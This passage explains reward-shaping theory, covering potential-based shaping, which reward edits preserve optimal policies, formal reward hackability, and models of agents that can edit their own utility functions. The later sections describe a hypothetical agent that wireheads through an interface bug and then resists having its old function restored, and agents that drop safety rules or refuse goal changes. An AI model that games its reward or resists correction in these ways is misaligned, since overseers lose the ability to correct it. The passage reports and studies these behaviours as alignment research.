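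The rule also shows how to add a constant reward per step safely when the agent can influence the length of an episode. With potentials of −5 everywhere except in final states, the agent gets 1 for each ordinary step and 5 for the last one, which is what an endless stream of 1s would be worth from that point on. A one-step episode earns a total bonus of 5, and a two-step episode earns $1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5$, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the task.

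Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode can give a harmful step a larger bonus than a useful one. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, stepping into lava ends the episode without reward. Their potentials were negative and rose towards 0 at the goal, so an agent halfway along the path got a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Stepping into the lava is still never optimal, because the total bonus is the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward. But the agent has to learn this, and during the first 500,000 steps of training, 53% of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

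### Why no other bonus is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that every bonus without the potential-based form makes the agent's best policy wrong for some combination of transition probabilities and base reward function.

A bonus that is not potential-based can change which behaviour is best. If the base reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a harmless bonus has to give every policy the same total. A bonus that is not potential-based gives different totals to some pair of routes from the same state, which makes one route better than the other when the agent can choose between them. If the base reward favours the route with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonuses, the agent takes the wrong route.

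A bonus that no potential can produce may still be harmless in some warehouses. Suppose the designers give the robot a bonus of 2 for riding the lift with the large parcel and never take it back. No potential can produce this bonus, but it is harmless in the original warehouse, where it raises the large parcel's return from 8 to 10. In a warehouse where the reward for the handover is only 3, the bonus raises the large parcel's return from 2.4 to 4.4. The robot would then choose the large parcel over the small one, whose return is 3.

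The robot can collect this bonus only once, so a bonus can mislead an agent even if the agent can't collect it repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about milestone bonuses in reward functions written by language models. Those functions are not restricted to the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The converse covers bonuses that designers choose without knowing the base reward or the environment. Doubling every reward is harmless but isn't a counterexample, because it adds a bonus equal to the base reward and so depends on knowing that reward. Designers who know the transition probabilities can also use many bonuses that would be unsafe in other environments. Skalse and colleagues characterised every reward change that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment.

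Designers often know only part of how an environment works. They may know that a robot moves on a grid, for example, but not where the walls are. Ng and colleagues' proof assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other, so it did not apply to a grid, where a robot cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential shaping is still the only safe kind of extra reward under a much weaker condition. Whenever a state has two possible successors, the designers must be unable to rule out that one action leads to the first and a different action to the second. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition. The condition fails if an episode begins with a coin toss that no action can affect. A bonus for heads would then leave every decision unchanged, even if the bonus were not potential-based.

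The proof treats potential shaping as a discounted version of the gradient in vector calculus. Gravity is a conservative force, which means that the work needed to move an object against it depends only on where the object starts and ends. Similarly, the total bonus from potential shaping depends only on the agent's first and last states and, because of discounting, the number of steps between them.

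This suggests a way to test whether a bonus is potential shaping without knowing the potential. If two two-step routes start in the same state and end in the same state, such as right then up and up then right, potential shaping must give them the same total discounted bonus. Jenner and colleagues proved that passing this test for every such pair is enough to show that the bonus is potential shaping, provided that any two steps out of a state can lead to a common state one step later. A grid on which the agent can reverse every move meets this condition, because the agent can return to the starting state after either step.

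### Changing potentials, advice about actions and games

Designers may want to revise the potentials during training, when they or the agent learn more about the task. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each step uses the potential in force on departure for the old state and the one in force on arrival for the new state:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

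The arrival term of one step then still cancels the departure term of the next. Suppose the potential upstairs rises from 5 to 12 while the robot is in the lift, and the other potentials are 0. Under the correct rule, the robot gains $0.8 \times 12 = 9.6$ in the lift and loses 12 at the handover, or 9.6 after discounting. If the program uses the old potential of 5 for the lift, the robot gains only $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ there. The large parcel's return falls to $8 + 4 - 9.6 = 2.4$, and the small parcel becomes the better choice.

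*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that when a potential depends on the learner, such as on its current policy, any guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to the original task.

Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended shaping in 2003 to potentials that also depend on the action, so that designers can recommend particular actions. The bonus is $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the next action. The terms still telescope, but the remaining $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$ now depends on the agent's first action. If the designers recommend the large parcel with a potential of 6 and set all other potentials to 0, the value of taking that parcel falls from 8 to 2, and the agent would choose the small parcel, which is still worth 3. The agent must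 therefore add the potential back when it compares actions, which gives $2 + 6 = 8$ for the large parcel.

The theorem also extends to games with several players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential shaping preserves all Nash equilibria and creates no new ones, even if each player has a different potential. If the other players' policies stay fixed, each player faces an ordinary MDP. Shaping then changes the value of all that player's policies by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the player could do better by switching policies.

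Lu and colleagues proved that in games, too, a bonus that isn't potential-based may change the equilibria for some transition probabilities and base rewards. The potentials of final states must again be 0, because otherwise a game can acquire a new equilibrium, as Grześ showed. Potential-based shaping then preserves the set of equilibria, but if there are several, it can still affect which one the players learn.

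## What is the full set of harmless edits in a known environment?

Some edits, like the bonus for riding the lift, are harmless in one environment but not in all. Skalse and colleagues set out to find every edit that is harmless in a given environment. For each object computed from a reward function, such as a Q-function or the set of optimal policies, they looked for a list of edits such that two reward functions give the same object if and only if edits on the list turn one into the other.

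The list of edits that preserve the optimal policies includes every edit that preserves the optimal Q-function, because the optimal Q-function determines the optimal policies. The reverse doesn't hold, because the optimal policies contain less information. The results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and fixed transition probabilities.

### Three kinds of edit to a printing press

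Suppose an agent manages a printing press that is either in use or out of use. Each day that the press is in use, the agent can run it, rest it or sell it. Running it gives a reward of 4 if the press survives the day and 0 if it breaks, which happens a quarter of the time. Resting it gives 1 and never breaks it. Selling it gives 6. A broken or sold press stays out of use, and all later rewards are 0.

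The expected reward for a run is 3. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value $V$ of running the press every day satisfies $V = 3 + 0.8 \times \tfrac34 \times V$, so $V = 7.5$. Resting it forever is worth 5 and selling it at once is worth 6, so the best policy is to run it.

**Successor redistribution** moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward:

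$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big].$$

For example, the designers could give a reward of 1.5 when the press survives a run and 7.5 when it breaks. The expected reward is still $\tfrac34 \times 1.5 + \tfrac14 \times 7.5 = 3$. Running the press every day used to return anything from 0 to 20, depending on when it broke, and now it always returns 7.5. The agent gets more reward on the day the press breaks, but it can only cause a breakdown by running the press, and the value of running it hasn't changed. Redistribution also allows any reward for a step that cannot happen, such as the press breaking while it rests.

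**A mask** changes the rewards only for a chosen set of steps. It is useful when the agent can never reach those steps. If every press arrived broken, the agent would never have a working one to run, rest or sell, so the designers could set the rewards for those three actions to anything without affecting any return the agent could get. These changes might still alter its Q-function and its policy, because both also cover states that the agent never enters.

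**An optimality-preserving transformation** lets the designers choose a new value $\Psi(s)$ for every state. They can then use any reward function $R_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before the edit and for no others. Suppose they want a press in use to be worth 10, and a press out of use to be worth 0 as before. Running it must then have an expected reward of $10 - 0.8 \times \tfrac34 \times 10 = 4$. Resting it can have any reward below $10 - 0.8 \times 10 = 2$, and selling it any reward below 10. Rewards of 4, −50 and 9.9 would all be acceptable.

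This works because at least one action in each state reaches equality, which makes the condition the Bellman optimality equation for the new rewards. That equation has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is the new optimal value function, and the actions that reach equality are the new best actions.

The condition also shows how much a single reward can change. If the designers keep the rewards for running and selling fixed, the press stays worth 7.5 as long as the reward for resting is below $7.5 - 0.8 \times 7.5 = 1.5$. They can raise it from 1 to 1.4 without changing the best policy. If they raise it to 1.6, resting forever is worth 8 and the agent stops running the press.

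### The list depends on the decision rule

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. The result on the ranking of all policies comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022).

| What has to stay the same | Edits that keep it the same, alone or combined | An edit to the press that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Successor redistribution | Potential shaping with a potential of 10 while the press is in use |
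| Softmax policy or maximum-entropy policy | Successor redistribution, potential shaping | Doubling every reward |
| Ranking of all policies | Successor redistribution, potential shaping, positive scaling | Raising the reward for resting to 1.4 |
| Set of optimal policies | All optimality-preserving transformations | Raising the reward for resting to 1.6 |
| Preferences between lotteries over histories | Positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every possible starting state, masks of unreachable steps | Paying 1.5 for surviving a run and 7.5 for breaking |

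The result for the Q-function follows from rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')\big] = Q_\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\pi(s',a')\big].$$

The Q-function and the expected rewards of the actions therefore determine each other. The equation gives an expected reward of $7.5 - 0.8 \times \tfrac34 \times 7.5 = 3$ for running the press. It does not determine how the 3 is split between surviving and breaking, so the designers can change the split. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to split, and every edit changes the Q-function.

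A *softmax* policy gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. The probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for good actions. The optimal Q-values for running, resting and selling the press are 7.5, 7 and 6, so with $\beta = 1$ the agent runs it with probability 55%, rests it with probability 33% and sells it with probability 12%. Potential shaping preserves the differences between these values, so it doesn't change the policy. Doubling every reward raises the probability of running the press to 71%, just as it made the maximum-entropy robot favour the large parcel more strongly.

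No other edits are harmless to a softmax policy, because the exact gaps between values can be calculated from its probabilities. For example, the logarithm of 55/33 is about 0.5, which is the gap between 7.5 and 7. The maximum-entropy agent has the same set of harmless edits.

The list of harmless edits is much longer for optimal policies, because an optimal policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. The list includes only edits that preserve the whole set of optimal policies, so it excludes setting every reward to 0, which makes every policy optimal.

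Successor redistribution is no longer harmless for an agent, or a person, who compares whole histories and gambles over them (the last row of the table). A history in which the press breaks on the first day returns 0 with the original rewards, which is worse than selling the press for 6, but 7.5 with the insurance payments, which is better. This reversal does not affect an agent that maximises expected return, because no policy can guarantee a breakdown.

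The insurance payments would affect a cautious agent that maximises the lowest return it could get. With the original rewards, this agent sells the press, because running it could return 0. The payments guarantee a return of 7.5 from running the press, so the agent runs it instead. Skalse and colleagues leave agents that care about risk to future work.

Potential shaping can also change preferences between histories that start in different states. Suppose half of all presses arrive broken, and the designers give a press in use a potential of 10. The return from selling a working press at once falls from 6 to −4, while the return from a press that arrives broken stays at 0, so the history with the broken press is now the better one. The agent's decisions don't change, because it does not choose which press it gets.

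### Edits that keep the ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state.

The proof becomes easier to follow if we count how often a policy takes each action. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The expected return of the policy is then

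$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. An agent that always runs the press has a count of 2.5 runs, which gives $2.5 \times 3 = 7.5$. One that always rests it has a count of 5 rests, which gives $5 \times 1 = 5$.

Because $J$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, two reward functions can rank all policies the same way only if $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ for some positive $a$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the same freedom for utilities. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ produces the factor $a$, so the rest of the edit must add the same amount, $b$, to every policy's return.

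A reward function that gives every policy the same return is called *trivial*. Constant reward functions are trivial, and Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that all other trivial reward functions come from applying potential shaping and successor redistribution to a constant one.

Raising the reward for resting the press to 1.4 is not on this list, because resting it forever would then be worth 7, more than the 6 from selling. This edit keeps the same best policies but changes how the others rank. Skalse and Abate proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that every environment has such edits unless it has only one state and two actions.

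The classification is also useful when designers are unsure of the reward function and want a policy that does well under a range of candidates. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) narrows this range by removing differences between candidates that are only potential shaping.

### When the transition probabilities change

Successor redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so an edit that was harmless can become harmful when they change. Suppose the press wears out and now breaks on half of its runs. With the original rewards, a run has an expected reward of 2 and running the press every day is worth $2/(1 - 0.8 \times \tfrac12) = 3.33$, so the agent should sell it for 6. With the insurance payments, running it still returns 7.5 whether or not the press breaks, so the agent keeps running it instead of selling it.

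Skalse and colleagues proved that this effect has no limit. Take any two sets of transition probabilities and any list of target rewards. Some redistribution is harmless under the first set, yet under the second it gives exactly the target as the expected reward of every action whose probabilities differ. For example, designers who wanted a run of the worn press to be worth 100 on average would need rewards $x$ for surviving and $y$ for breaking that satisfy

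$$\tfrac34 x + \tfrac14 y = 3 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y = 100.$$

The solution is $x = -94$ and $y = 294$. Such equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Even a small change in the probabilities is enough if the rewards are large. If the chance of a breakdown rose only from 25% to 26%, rewards of −2,422 and 7,278 would have the same effect. Designers can limit the damage by keeping the rewards for different outcomes close together, because the expected reward changes by the change in probability times the gap between the rewards. With the insurance payments, the gap is 6, so a change of one percentage point adds only 0.06 to the expected reward.

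Tests in the original environment would not expose the problem, because an agent that maximises expected return, or even a softmax agent, would behave the same with rewards of −94 and 294 as with 4 and 0. The theorem requires a reward function that depends on the next state, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

Potential shaping is more robust because it is harmless under any transition probabilities, provided the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With a potential of 10 while the press is in use, the agent loses 2 on each day the press stays in use and 10 on the day it goes out of use. The average loss for a run is 4. If the designers subtracted 4 for every run, whatever the outcome, the edit would combine shaping with redistribution and be harmless for the original press.

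For the worn press, the correct average loss is 6. An agent that loses only 4 would value running the press every day at $(2 - 4)/0.6 = -3.33$ and selling it at $6 - 10 = -4$, so the agent would wrongly run it. If the agent lost the correct amount for each outcome, running the press would be worth −6.67 and the agent would sell it.

Potential shaping also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the agent with the original press has $\gamma = 0.5$. Selling is worth 6 and running is worth 4.8, so the agent should sell. If the designers mistakenly calculate the bonuses with $\gamma = 0.8$, selling is worth −4 and running is worth −1.6, so the agent runs the press. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping with the wrong discount factor can change the optimal policies in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next. Changing the starting probabilities is less troublesome, because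 two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order will still do so after the change.

Skalse and Abate found that an edit can preserve the ranking of policies under all transition probabilities without being potential shaping or positive scaling. Suppose running the press gives a reward of 1 if it survives and 0.5 if it breaks, and nothing else gives any reward. Swapping the two numbers is neither shaping nor scaling, but it preserves the ranking. However often the press breaks, a run has a positive expected reward before and after the swap, so the better policy is always the one with the higher discounted count of runs.

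### Edits that never reverse a comparison

Designers might accept a reward function that loses some distinctions between policies, as long as it never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

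$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if an agent that improves its return under one can never do worse under the other. Its return under the other may stay the same, so this condition is weaker than requiring both functions to rank all policies identically.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room. The robot's designers replace the true rewards with simpler ones.

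| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Simplified rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: cleaning only the attic now beats cleaning the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: cleaning the attic and bedroom now beats cleaning only the kitchen |

The simplification in the first row is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. The second policy scores higher under the true rewards (1.2 to 1), but the first scores higher under the simplified rewards (1 to 0.8).

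Cleaning only the attic is a third of the way from the worst policy to the best under the true rewards, and half of the way under the simplified ones. A gamble that gives the best policy with a probability between a third and a half, and the worst policy otherwise, therefore ranks above cleaning only the attic under the true rewards and below it under the simplified ones. To avoid such reversals, two reward functions must both place each policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, and so rank all policies alike.

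The argument assumes that the agent can toss a coin once to choose a policy and then stick to it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved the same result for agents whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable over all such policies, then either they rank the policies in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that it makes all policies equally good. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. Together with the result on rankings, it implies that potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling are the only unhackable edits to a non-trivial reward function, apart from edits that make it trivial.

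The theorem still applies even if we rule out bad policies, because it covers any set that contains some policy and all policies that differ from it only by small changes in action probabilities. Examples are the set of policies within a given distance of the best one and the set of policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in each state.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of policies that never randomise. For finite sets, Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the action counts $F^\pi$ of all the policies lie on a single line. Expected return rises, falls or stays constant along a line, so a reward function that gives two different points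 on the line the same return must give every point on it the same return.

Unhackability is a very strict standard, because a single reversed pair of policies violates it, even if the loss is tiny and the agent would never find either policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward function may cause no trouble in practice. But they still take the theorem as a reason to doubt that designers can safely use a reward function for a narrow task as a substitute for their broader values. They think preventing reward hacking requires limiting the agent's policies or how hard it optimises, or using methods that don't optimise a reward function.

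The designers' model of the environment may also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and compares two sets of transition probabilities, such as those in a simulator and those in reality. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that depend on the past, some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality, unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them makes every policy equally good. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies may not prevent these reversals. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals larger than a chosen size.

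## Which edits would an agent itself choose, refuse or ignore?

The invariance theorems compare agents whose reward functions never change. An agent that can edit its own function also has to decide whether to do so, and Everitt and colleagues (2016) built a model of this decision. Every action in the model has two parts:

$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t,\ u_{t+1}).$$

The first part, $\breve{a}_t$, is what the agent does in the world, such as picking up a parcel. The second part is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current utility function by selecting it again.

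In the model, the agent can install any function at any step without penalty, which is much more control than real agents have over their own code. Everitt and colleagues exaggerated this ability on purpose, because if an agent with so much freedom leaves its goal alone, so will one with fewer opportunities to change it.

### Which function scores the future?

An edit's appeal to an agent depends on how the agent evaluates what happens afterwards. The *successor* is the agent that exists after the edit and acts on the new reward function. Everitt and colleagues add an *ignorant* agent to the hedonistic and realistic ones described earlier. The three differ in which reward function they use to score later steps and in whose choices they expect at those steps.

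| Agent | Function that scores a later step | Choices it expects at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at that step | Its own or its successor's |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its own |
| Realistic | The present one | Its successor's |

If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, the three agents maximise

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]}_{\text{hedonistic}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]}_{\text{ignorant}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]}_{\text{realistic}}.$$

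The subscript "ig" marks a forecast in which the present policy chooses every later action, whatever edits the agent makes. The subscript "re" marks a forecast in which the policy in force at the time chooses each action. Everitt and colleagues defined the hedonistic agent with the "ig" forecast, but their theorem about it holds with either.

A standard reinforcement learner is hedonistic if its reward function can change, because it maximises the rewards it will actually receive. An agent is typically ignorant if its designers treated it as separate from its environment, so that its model of the world contains no actions that affect the agent itself.

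The results also assume *modification independence*, which means that utilities and the environment's responses may depend on what the agent has done in the world, but not on which functions it has selected. Designers could depart from this assumption by penalising every self-edit, but the penalty would also deter useful edits, such as one that makes the agent's program run faster without changing what it does. It may be hard to write a penalty that spares exactly the useful ones.

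### Five edits to the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot can make one free edit to its reward function before its shift. The present function gives 3 for delivering the small parcel and 8 for the large one, and no function may give more than 20. (A positive affine transformation converts the original model's utilities, which run from 0 to 1, to the scale used here, which runs from −1 to 20.) The last three columns show how much each kind of robot expects to get.

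| Edit | New numbers (small, large) | Parcel the successor delivers | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 8 | Large | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Double both | 6, 16 | Large | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Add 4 | 7, 12 | Large | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Subtract 4 | −1, 4 | Large | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Swap them | 8, 3 | Small | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Give 20 for everything | 20, 20 | Either | 20 | 8 | 3 to 8 |

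The hedonistic robot likes the constant function best, then doubling, then adding 4. It would give up as much as 4 units of reward to avoid the subtraction, even though that edit leaves its behavior unchanged, and nothing to avoid the swap, which changes its behavior.

The ignorant robot expects 8 in every row, so it is indifferent to all five edits. Its forecast for the swap is wrong, because it expects to deliver the large parcel but its successor will deliver the small one. If someone offered it an extra 0.01 to accept the swap, it would take the offer and lose 5 by its current standard.

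The realistic robot is indifferent to doubling, adding and subtracting, and it refuses the swap. Whether it refuses the constant function depends on how the successor chooses between options that score the same. The robot loses nothing if the successor always picks the large parcel, perhaps because that option comes first in a list. It loses 5 if the successor always picks the small parcel, and 2.5 on average if the successor tosses a coin.

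### Why hedonistic agents edit themselves

Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic robot's first choice. Let $u'$ be the function that gives the maximum utility of 1 to every history. A policy that selects $u'$ at every step is then optimal for a hedonistic agent. The proof is short. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

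and the agent gets exactly this much by installing $u'$, whatever it does in the world.

Other edits can be just as good to the hedonistic robot. If a function gave 20 for the large parcel and still gave 3 for the small one, the robot would expect 20 from it too, because it is certain to succeed, and would keep doing its job. If the handover could fail, the robot would expect less than 20 from this function and would strictly prefer the constant one. So a hedonistic agent has the most reason to abandon the tasks at which it is most likely to fail.

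In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent plays chess by submitting moves as strings through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether someone has just won. The designers intend it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command. It then has no reason to play well and needs only to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, such an agent cares about nothing except surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop. They also think the agent might not mind being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

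### Why ignorant agents might

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent's value does not depend on its edits. Suppose two policies differ only in the successor they install at the present step. An ignorant agent uses the present policy to forecast every later action, so it predicts the same actions in both cases. By modification independence, the environment then responds in the same way and the present function gives the same scores. The two policies therefore have equal value, and an optimal ignorant agent may choose either.

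The danger with an ignorant agent is that it may make a harmful edit by accident. It doesn't seek out such edits, but it will drive over a switch that changes its goal if the switch lies on the shortest route.

An agent can do worse by overlooking an edit, even one it can't prevent. Heinisch compared similar agents in the 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions*, and a commenter described a game in which an agent sends two messages, each either A or B. Under the agent's present function, AA is worth 10, BB 1, BA 0 and AB −1. Between the two messages, a program will swap the values of AA and AB.

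An ignorant agent sends A because it expects to send A again and get 10. But after the exchange, its successor prefers AB, so it sends B. The result, AB, is worth −1 by the original function. A realistic agent foresees that its successor will send B either way, so it sends B first and gets 1. A hedonistic agent sends A because it expects AB to be worth 10 by its successor's function.

### Why realistic agents make only harmless edits

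Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would want to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Theorem 16 is a formal version of this argument. If the agent's first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic standard, then every later policy $\pi_t$ that it installs satisfies

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

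for every history $h$ that the agent's actions can lead to. By the original function, the later policies are exactly as good as the first one.

Suppose the agent is considering a successor that would choose a worse action, by the present function, after one particular observation. The agent could install this successor or keep its present policy while taking the same action in the world. Keeping the present policy is better after that observation and at least as good after every other. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an agent that picks the best option won't do it. Any successor it installs must therefore also act optimally by the present function. The same argument applies to the successor's own edits, and so on indefinitely.

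If the chess player is a realistic agent, it would not exploit the bug in the interface, because its successor would have maximum utility whatever it played and would therefore win fewer games. But the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the agent might still tamper with the program that reports the result (input tampering).

An earlier theorem in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this is also true of ignorant agents, since they are indifferent between editing and not editing. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. It still allows harmless edits.

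The theorem requires a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best possible value by up to $\varepsilon$. If a later policy will lose $\delta$ from step $t$ onward, that loss is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. A perfect agent accepts no loss at all, so $\delta$ must be 0, which gives a much shorter proof of Theorem 16. But an imperfect agent may accept any loss up to

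$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},$$

which grows exponentially with $t$ until there is nothing left to lose. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and utilities between 0 and 1, the most that an agent can lose is 5. If it tolerates a loss of 0.05 today, it may install a policy that loses 0.47 from ten steps later, or everything from 21 steps later.

The warehouse robot would face the same problem if it worked one shift a day with a discount factor of 0.8 per day. A swap that affected a single shift 30 days from now would reduce its discounted return by only $0.8^{30} \times 5 \approx 0.006$. If the robot ignores differences below 0.01, it won't reliably refuse that swap.

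These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. The agent never loses more than $\varepsilon$ of its own discounted utility, but the loss is serious if the designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning easier. Wrong beliefs are less dangerous than careless choices. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but this bound does not grow over time, because the agent never installs a successor that it judges to be worse.

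### Does rationality require the present function?

The theorems describe what follows from each way of scoring the future, but they don't settle which way is rational. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because it fails to achieve the goal only after it has stopped having it.

A critic replied with a slightly simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, whether or not she will mind on the second, because she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting a necessary means to it.

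In the model's terms, the critic assumes that Marian scores the second day with the function she has on the first. Southan and colleagues reject that assumption, but they don't think she is hedonistic either, since they claim only that abandoning her goal is permissible, not that she has any reason to seek easier ones. The dispute is partly about what it means to have a goal. If having a goal includes wanting the world to turn out a certain way, regardless of who is around to want it, the realistic agent is the natural model and the critic is right. Designers have to specify which function an agent applies to the future as well as what it values, because its values alone don't determine its attitude to edits.

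### The realistic agent's indifference class

A realistic agent cares about an edit only because of what its successor will do, so changing its utility function is just one way of changing its policy. If an edit uses no resources and has no side effects, the agent is indifferent to it exactly when the successor will still act optimally by the current utility function in the situations that will arise.

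Let $u$ be the present function and $u'$ the new one. If the agent doesn't know how its successor breaks ties, every action that is best by $u'$ must also be among the best by $u$:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*_{u'}(h,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q^*_{u}(h,a) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that may arise.}$$

If it does know, only the actions that the successor will actually take have to be on the right-hand side.

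Every policy-invariant edit meets this condition, because it makes the two sets equal. But the condition also allows edits that make some of the optimal actions suboptimal. Suppose the warehouse has two lifts that are equally good by the robot's present reward function, and an edit adds 0.1 for using the left one. The right lift is no longer optimal, so the edit is not policy-invariant. The realistic robot is still indifferent to it, because a successor that always takes the left lift does as well as any other by the present function.

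The robot would mind the reverse edit. Once it values the left lift at 0.1 more, removing that bonus would let its successor use the right lift, which might score 0.1 lower under the robot's new reward function. A realistic agent can therefore be indifferent to an edit and then refuse to undo it. Edits that add new ties are risky for such an agent, and the constant function is the extreme case because it makes every action tie in every situation.

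The condition also excludes situations that cannot arise. Once the robot is upstairs with the large parcel and can only hand it over, it can no longer choose between the parcels. It then loses nothing for the rest of the shift if their rewards are swapped, although an hour earlier it would have given up nearly 5 in reward to prevent the swap.

A commenter on the paper by Southan and colleagues gave a more worrying example. An agent's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it plans to obtain materials first. While it obtains them, it could drop the rule against killing. If killing someone would not produce more paperclips at the next step, the successor acts the same way with or without the rule, so the agent has no reason to keep it. An agent that saw even a small chance that killing would help would refuse to drop the rule. How well a realistic agent protects its goals therefore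 depends on how well it forecasts the situations ahead.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues (2021) reached the same condition in a model where both the agent and the user can change the implemented reward function. They call the realistic agent "TI-considering" (TI stands for time inconsistency) because it takes into account that it may later act on a different function and undo its earlier work. In Hudson's model, the goal is part of the state, and each goal also has an optimal policy that anticipates what the agent will do under every other goal. These policies form an equilibrium, as if the agent's present and future versions were different players in a game.

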